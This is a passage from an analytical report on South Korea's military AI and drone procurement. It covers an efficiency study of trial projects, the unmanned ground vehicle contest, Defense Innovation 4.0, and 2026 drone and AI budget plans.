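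The method, data envelopment analysis (DEA), compares each project with any other project, or weighted average of several, that satisfied its users at least as much with less money and time. The score is the share of its own cost and time that the project would have needed to do as well as the best of these. A score of 1 means that no such comparison used less of both, so the project counts as efficient.

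| Project | Cost | Time | Satisfaction | Score | DAPA's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-jamming sensor | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 1.00 | High |
| Anti-drone gun | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 1.00 | High |
| Rifle-armed drone | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 1.00 | High |
| Coastal guard drone | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 1.00 | High |
| Unmanned vehicle | 0.72 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | High |
| Hydrogen-powered drone | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 1.00 | Middle |
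| Small reconnaissance drone | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.86 | Low |
| Fixed-wing reconnaissance drone | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.67 | Middle |

The anti-jamming sensor, for example, satisfied its users more than the small reconnaissance drone did, with 86% of the drone's time and 83% of its cost. The drone scores 0.86 because, judged against the sensor, it could have cut both its time and its cost to 86% of what they were.

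Six of the 14 projects came out as efficient. DAPA had given its highest grade, for military usefulness, to five of those six and to none of the other eight. Bae takes the match as a sign that the method is practical. It is weaker support than it looks, because DAPA used the same three measures to choose and evaluate projects, so some agreement was likely.

The coastal guard drone scores a perfect 1, although only one of the 14 products satisfied its users less. The anti-drone gun took the same time, cost much less and satisfied its users more. The sensor and the rifle-armed drone also took no longer, cost less and satisfied their users more. The coastal drone still scores 1 because no project was quicker, and a score falls below 1 only if both cost and time could have been cut. It would have scored 1 even if it had cost ten times as much and satisfied none of its users. A stricter form of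 DEA also checks for waste in a single input, and the coastal drone would fail that check.

Each of the six efficient projects was the best in the group on one measure. Four tied for the shortest time, the hydrogen-powered drone was the cheapest, and the unmanned vehicle had the most satisfied users.

The scores do not match well with what happened to the products. The coastal guard drone has a perfect score and a high grade from DAPA, but Yang Nak-gyu reported that the services had rejected it. The fixed-wing reconnaissance drone has a score of only 0.67 and a middling grade, but it was the one that had received a requirement decision by 2022.

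The study may have mixed up the two drones. Swapping them would give the better grade to the drone that the Joint Chiefs adopted, and the higher cost to the one with the larger published budget. However, it would also leave the rejected drone with the more satisfied users, and the cost figures for the anti-drone gun and the small reconnaissance drone do not match the published budgets either.

Scores like these can help identify a trial that took far more time or money than others with similarly satisfied users. The smartphone-based command system for small units took the longest of the 14 and had the lowest score, 0.46, so DAPA would have had good reason to ask why. The scores don't show whether the military needed a product or whether it would work in a war. They also don't reflect the worst delays, because the study left out unfinished projects.

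### The vehicle that won the trial and lost the order

The unmanned vehicle had the most satisfied users in Bae's study. Hyundai Rotem won the trial contract in November 2020 with a vehicle based on its HR-Sherpa. DAPA had set aside 4 billion won, but the competing companies bid zero won to build up a delivery record, and the evaluation ended in a tie, according to Asia Economy's *Unmanned Vehicle Competition Between Hanwha and Hyundai Rotem for Orders*. At the time, DAPA settled ties by drawing lots. In March 2021 it changed the rule so that the product with the better main performance figures would win.

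Dominguez and Kim (2021) reported that Hyundai Rotem handed over two vehicles to the Army in July 2021 for six months of trials. The trials, held partly in the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas, ended by January 2022. The vehicles drove set routes by themselves and followed other vehicles automatically.

Hyundai Rotem and Hanwha Aerospace, which makes the Arion-SMET, competed separately for the 49.6 billion won purchase that followed. They disagreed over how to score the tests. According to Yang Nak-gyu's *'Hanwha Aerospace vs. Hyundai Rotem' Showdown*, Hyundai Rotem wanted full credit if its vehicle did better in the tests than in its written proposal, while Hanwha wanted the proposal's figures to be the upper limit. DAPA decided not to count results above the proposals, which critics called unfair. In March 2026, Hanwha alone went through about three weeks of Army tests. Hyundai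 Rotem agreed to take part in early April.

DAPA chose Hanwha's vehicle on 16 July 2026 and signed the production contract on 4 September, according to Choi Ran (2026), *한화, K9·천무 무인화 추진…2030년 UGV 풀라인업 구축* ("Hanwha to develop unmanned K9 and Chunmoo, full range of ground vehicles by 2030"). The Army and Marines are due to receive the vehicles in 2027 and 2028, at least five years after the trial ended. They will be the Army's first unmanned ground vehicles in regular service. The competition may have produced a better vehicle, but the troops' experience with the HR-Sherpa did not determine the choice.

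Arion-SMET can carry at least 450 kg and has a remotely controlled 7.62 mm machine gun. According to Choi Ran (2026), in *[현장] 병사 대신 먼저 달린다⋯우리 군 '무인전투차량' 아리온스멧 공개* ("First in, ahead of the soldiers: Arion-SMET, our military's unmanned combat vehicle, on show"), an operator can drive it from more than 10 km away. If the radio link fails, the vehicle drives itself back the way it came. This partly answers Yang Uk's worry about wartime radio links, because the Army would get its vehicle back but the soldiers at the front would be without it.

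## What Defense Innovation 4.0 kept and changed

Yoon Suk-yeol succeeded Moon in May 2022, and his government replaced Defense Reform 2.0 with Defense Innovation 4.0. The Ministry of National Defense outlined the new plan that year and adopted it as a basic plan in March 2023. Its aim, a military strong in AI and other new technology, was close to what Moon's ministers had promised, but the ministry presented the plan as a break with how reform had worked since 2006.

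### The ministry's verdict on earlier reform

*국방혁신 4.0* ("Defense Innovation 4.0"), a short 2022 paper from the Ministry of National Defense, argues for a break with gradual reform. Since 2006 the military had cut troops slowly and in stages to avoid opening a gap in the country's defences. The ministry concluded that this approach, applied to every part of the military at once, was too slow for the new technology. Reform had made the force lighter but had done little to replace troop numbers with advanced weapons, which was its intended purpose.

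This verdict covers four presidents, two of them conservatives like Yoon, and it came from the ministry's own Defense Reform Office, which had been in charge of bringing AI and drones into service since 2021. Both facts make it less likely to be just a new government's usual criticism of old plans. It also fits Yang Uk's finding, based on equipment figures, that there was no fundamental change between 2006 and 2018.

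The ministry also cited falling births. South Korea had 290,000 men aged 20 in 2021, and the ministry expected 244,000 in 2030, 227,000 in 2035 and only 135,000 in 2040. This forecast is more reliable than most because the men who will turn 20 in 2040 had already been born when the ministry made it. Under the existing conscription rules, the ministry expected a standing force of 350,000 to 365,000 by 2040, far below Moon's target of 500,000. The steepest fall would come after 2035, and a weapon requested through the ordinary process in 2022 might not arrive until shortly before then.

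### Missiles move to the top

The plan had 16 tasks in five fields. The Ministry of National Defense rearranged the fields between its 2022 paper and the version on its website, *Defense Innovation 4.0*.

| Place | 2022 paper | Adopted plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research and procurement system | Countering North Korean nuclear weapons and missiles |
| 2 | Science and technology base | Strategy and ways of fighting |
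| 3 | Force structure and management | Advanced forces built around AI |
| 4 | Strategy and ways of fighting | Force structure, education and training |
| 5 | Advanced weapons, including those against North Korean missiles | Research and procurement system |

Missiles, previously part of the last field on the list, became a separate field at the top, and procurement moved from first to last. The order alone proves little, but the minister's instructions were consistent with it. On 10 August 2022, Defence Minister Lee Jong-seop told officials to put the "three-axis system" and manned-unmanned teaming first in the budget, according to Yang Nak-gyu's *Defense Minister Lee Jong-seop*.

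The first axis, Kill Chain, is meant to detect preparations for a North Korean missile attack and strike first. The second shoots down missiles after launch. The third, "massive punishment and retaliation", would destroy North Korea's command headquarters in response to an attack. The equipment includes five reconnaissance satellites, early-warning radar, interceptors and rocket launchers.

This partly answered Cha Du-hyeogn and Yang Uk, who had complained that the Moon government never ranked its threats. The ranking mattered more because satellites, interceptors and drones were competing for a weapons budget that had stopped growing. Spending on new capabilities rose by 13.7% in 2019, fell by 1.8% in 2022 and rose by 1.3% in 2023, according to the ministry's 2023 *국방과학기술혁신 기본계획* ("Basic plan for defence science and technology innovation").

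The weapons predate this priority. In the same document, the ministry lists a submarine-launched ballistic missile, a supersonic cruise missile and a more powerful ballistic missile among the results of its previous technology policy, which dates from July 2019.

### Trial units with a new job

Each service was to have a pilot unit for manned-unmanned teaming. The Air Force's was the 20th Fighter Wing, which under Moon had been a "smart unit" testing drones for base security and live monitoring of the base. Its new job was to find out whether fighters could fly in formation with stealthy unmanned aircraft. This was a quite different and much harder task, and earlier work such as tracking the base's electricity use would be of little help with it.

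Under Moon, the Army had launched Army TIGER 4.0, a vision of ground forces that would use AI and digital networks and fight alongside unmanned machines. In 2022 the defence ministry built directly on this by making a brigade of the 25th Division the Army TIGER pilot unit. The brigade would combine unmanned combat vehicles, attack helicopters and drones under one control system, and test how well they attacked and survived. The Navy's 5th Flotilla was to work on clearing mines with autonomous detectors, and the 1st Marine Division on landings with robots that remove obstacles.

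Yang writes that the ministry wanted the units to work out which machines the military needed and how to organise troops around them. This was sensible, because officers had long struggled to write requirements for AI systems they had never used. The units also gave the services a place to run the field experiments that Yang Uk said they could not afford.

Progress has been slow. *South Korean Army seeks to adopt AI, robotics in combat support* (Hwang, 2026) describes a TIGER brigade experimenting with two four-legged robots and an unmanned ground vehicle nearly four years after the ministry announced the pilot units. By then, the Army was also looking for AI and robots for maintenance, supply and medical units because it had too few conscripts.

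### From recognition to decision

Yoon's ministry divided military AI into three stages. In the first, recognition, software finds and identifies things in images, radar returns or other signals. In the second, judgement, software assesses situations and machines become partly autonomous, as with drone swarms or "intelligent" tanks and ships. In the third, decision, the ministry expected AI combat staff, command systems that choose the best response, and fully autonomous weapons.

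Manned-unmanned teaming develops in similar stages. People first control the machines remotely, then supervise machines that do part of the work themselves, and eventually the machines operate on their own. The question raised by the KAIST boycott becomes harder to avoid at the final stage, because a fully autonomous weapon could attack without a person approving the target.

The stages gave the ministry an order of work, which its 2021 AI strategy had lacked because it listed 13 tasks side by side. But the first stage consisted largely of projects from the Moon years, including the coastal surveillance system, the software that combined satellite and aircraft images, and the program that read chest X-rays. The ministry also planned to introduce AI step by step, despite having criticised gradual reform in 2022. This was reasonable given how little of the technology was ready.

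### The offices behind the plan

Much of the new plan came from people and offices already at work under Moon. In the 2021 reorganisation, the ministry changed the title of an existing senior post to defence innovation technology officer. Yang reported that the job included redesigning future units and forces. The post belonged to the Defense Reform Office, which wrote the 2022 paper.

The science and technology plan shows the handover more clearly, because work on it began under Moon and continued under Yoon Suk-yeol. The defence ministry set up a working group for the plan in November 2021, with the science and trade ministries, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the services, DAPA and ADD. The group held its first five working meetings between February and May 2022 and chose 30 priority technologies that summer. The government adopted the plan in April 2023.

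The defence AI centre was a more visible change. Yoon's ministry planned it to coordinate the bureaus that had worked separately on AI under Moon, and partly modelled it on American and British defence AI offices. It opened on 1 April 2024 at ADD in Daejeon, according to DefenseMirror's *South Korea Launches Artificial Intelligence Research Centre for Defense* (2024). CGTN's *ROK sets up research center on defense artificial intelligence* (2024) reported a staff of 110 soldiers and civilian researchers. They were to work on manned-unmanned teaming, battlefield awareness and adapting civilian AI.

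Those are mostly research tasks, and ADD was already doing AI research. A centre inside a weapons laboratory is badly placed to direct ministry bureaus or the services. The centre gave military AI a dedicated organisation and more specialists, but probably did less for coordination.

### Shortening the queue

The adopted plan promised a much shorter acquisition process. On its web page about procurement and AI, the ministry proposed simplifying requirements planning, letting each service run some of its own research projects, and reorganising the fast-track scheme. The 2023 technology plan includes a new budget line for rapid research and development. The old scheme had bought only finished products, so paying for some development removed one cause of delay.

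A larger change took effect on 1 July 2026, under the next government. A ministry notice of May 2026 describes a new system, integrated requirement planning, that combines steps officials used to take one after another. The study of whether to develop or buy a weapon now comes before the requirement decision, so the Joint Chiefs can consider technology and procurement when they decide.

This addresses Kim, Jang and Choi's complaint that late reviews sent programmes back to the start. But the old checks found real faults, and reviewers may find fewer if they work to the same deadline as the officials promoting the weapon.

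The reform also leaves the two legal classes of equipment in place. In its 2023 technology plan, the ministry said that having separate offices, budgets and procedures for weapons, support equipment and information systems did not suit research that needed a joint approach.

### Continuity or break?

In AI and drones, Yoon's plan looks mostly like a continuation of Moon's. The ministry took over Moon's projects and trial units, and again promised that machines would make up for missing conscripts. The legal basis was still the defence reform law of 2006. The "4.0" refers partly to new technology and partly to this being the fourth major defence plan since the 1980s, with all the plans from Roh to Moon counted together as the third.

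The ministry's claim of a break is stronger for missiles and the size of the force. Moon's planners had aimed for a fixed number of troops, while Yoon's had to design a military for a population that could not supply that many. Pilot units with combat tasks were also a real advance on smart bases. But the promised break in procurement came late, as lawmakers did not pass the change behind integrated requirement planning until December 2025, after Yoon had left office.

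### Twenty thousand drones

The government of Lee Jae-myung, who became president in 2025, has gone much further on drones. On 26 June 2026, Defence Minister Ahn Gyu-baek announced that the military would quickly buy more than 20,000 cheap, expendable drones (Jeon Hyun-geon, 2026, *S. Korea to field 20,000 drones, train 500,000 'drone warriors'*). In 2020 the services owned fewer than 1,000 commercial drones. The new drones include short-range reconnaissance drones and small loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target and then crash into it. The wars in Ukraine and the Middle East had shown what large numbers of such drones could do.

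Ahn also wanted every service member to be able to fly a drone, and planned to buy about 60,000 for training. If the drones arrive on time, platoons will wait a little less than the ten years Yang Uk forecast.

The ministry is also breaking up the Drone Operations Command, the central body for military drones. It will move the command's units to the services, so that each can scout and strike with its own drones. The command's headquarters will become a Defense Drone Headquarters, which will develop ways of using drones and support their purchase. This could give companies a clearer idea of what the troops need, which they lacked under rapid demonstration acquisition.

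The policy also includes a military certification system for commercial drones. Companies could then resolve problems with encryption and radio equipment before bidding. Such problems had delayed deliveries under Moon. The ministry will also standardise batteries and munitions, and open military training grounds to drone companies.

Unmanned ground vehicles have fared worse. Financial News (2026) reported in September that the government had cut the 2027 budget for Hanwha's vehicle to 3% of the amount requested, while almost fully funding imported loitering munitions. DAPA had signed the production contract only days earlier, and the cut puts the 2027 deliveries in doubt.

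### Civilian AI, with more money

The ministry told a reporter in 2025 that it was moving from studying AI to adopting it (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea to move decisively in adopting AI in defense operations*). It would start with administration, personnel management and surveillance, because large-scale use in combat would take longer. Moon's ministry had started in much the same areas. Ahn has since called for AI to take over watching the border and coasts, according to Herald Business. This was already a goal in 2020.

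The main programme for civilian AI is the Defense AX (AI transformation) Sprint. In August 2026 Edaily reported that the ministry had chosen the organisations to carry out 20 projects, with 40 billion won of government money up to 2027. The projects try AI that already works in civilian life in military units, then spread it across the armed forces, the same order as in rapid demonstration acquisition. The average of 2 billion won per project is modest. The total is close to the 36.9 billion won that Moon's ministers promised in February 2022, but covers a shorter period.

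The wider budget has grown much more. MLex's *South Korean defense ministry to spend 55% more on AI, new tech* (2026) reports planned spending of 772.7 billion won on AI and manned-unmanned teaming in 2027. Yoo Seon-hee's *네이버는 지휘통제, SKT는 특화 LLM* ("Naver goes for command and control, SKT for specialised language models") (2026) puts the AI budget alone at 361 billion won. The ministry spent about 38 billion won a year on AI technology between 2017 and 2021, though the two AI figures may not cover the same things.

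Naver, a large technology company that had shown little interest in defence, now has a team for it, as does the telecoms company KT. Security rules limit the use of foreign AI, so Korean firms face less competition in defence than in the civilian market. By early August 2026 the ministry had picked Hanwha Systems and Naver Cloud as preferred bidders for a 24.2 billion won project to build a large language model for command and control, according to Kang Seong-jeon (2026) in *242억원 '국방 특화 LLM' 사업 한화·네이버클라우드 컨소시엄 우협 선정* ("Hanwha and Naver Cloud preferred for defence language model"). The project runs until February 2030. Unless the contract allows the original model to be replaced, the system will be badly out of date by then.

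The ministry is also opening five research hubs to bring soldiers, universities and companies together. The first, run with Ajou University in Pangyo, south of Seoul, opened on 12 October 2026 and will train robots to clear mines, dispose of bombs and detect dangerous chemicals. The other planned sites include one in Seoul for command systems that use classified data and one in Daejeon supported by KAIST (Jhoo, 2026, *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems*).

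Data remains a problem. In July 2026 the ministry published specifications for a 21.4 billion won upgrade to its AI platform that would allow AI training on military secrets, according to Kang's *군사비밀 데이터도 AI 학습에 활용* ("Military secrets to be used for AI training"). That would remove one of the obstacles Bae described, if the services have kept and labelled the records.

The government had promised a defence data centre in its 2019 AI strategy. In October 2026 the ministry was preparing to commission a study of the site and cost of a defence AI data centre, with results due in the second half of 2027. Kang's *육·해·공에 흩어진 GPU 통합* ("Combining GPUs scattered across the Army, Navy and Air Force") explains that the military's separate networks still run their own AI computers. The centre would pool the processors and collect data from all the services. Oh Dong-ryong's *국방부, '소버린 AI'·국방AI법으로 신뢰 기반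 구축 나선다* ("Defence ministry to build trust with 'sovereign AI' and a defence AI law") (2026) reports that the ministry was also still working towards a defence AI law, another task from Yoon's plan.

Budget rules can still stop a project before it gets that far. At a seminar in August 2026, a specialist from SK Telecom described a project whose computers alone would cost at least 3 billion won, while the requirement form capped the whole project at 1 billion. SK Telecom has an interest in bigger contracts, but a former head of the Army's logistics command told the same seminar that officials were considering more flexible limits for AI projects (Lee Na-yeon, 2026, *국방 AI도 '풀스택'* ["Defence AI goes 'full stack' too"]).
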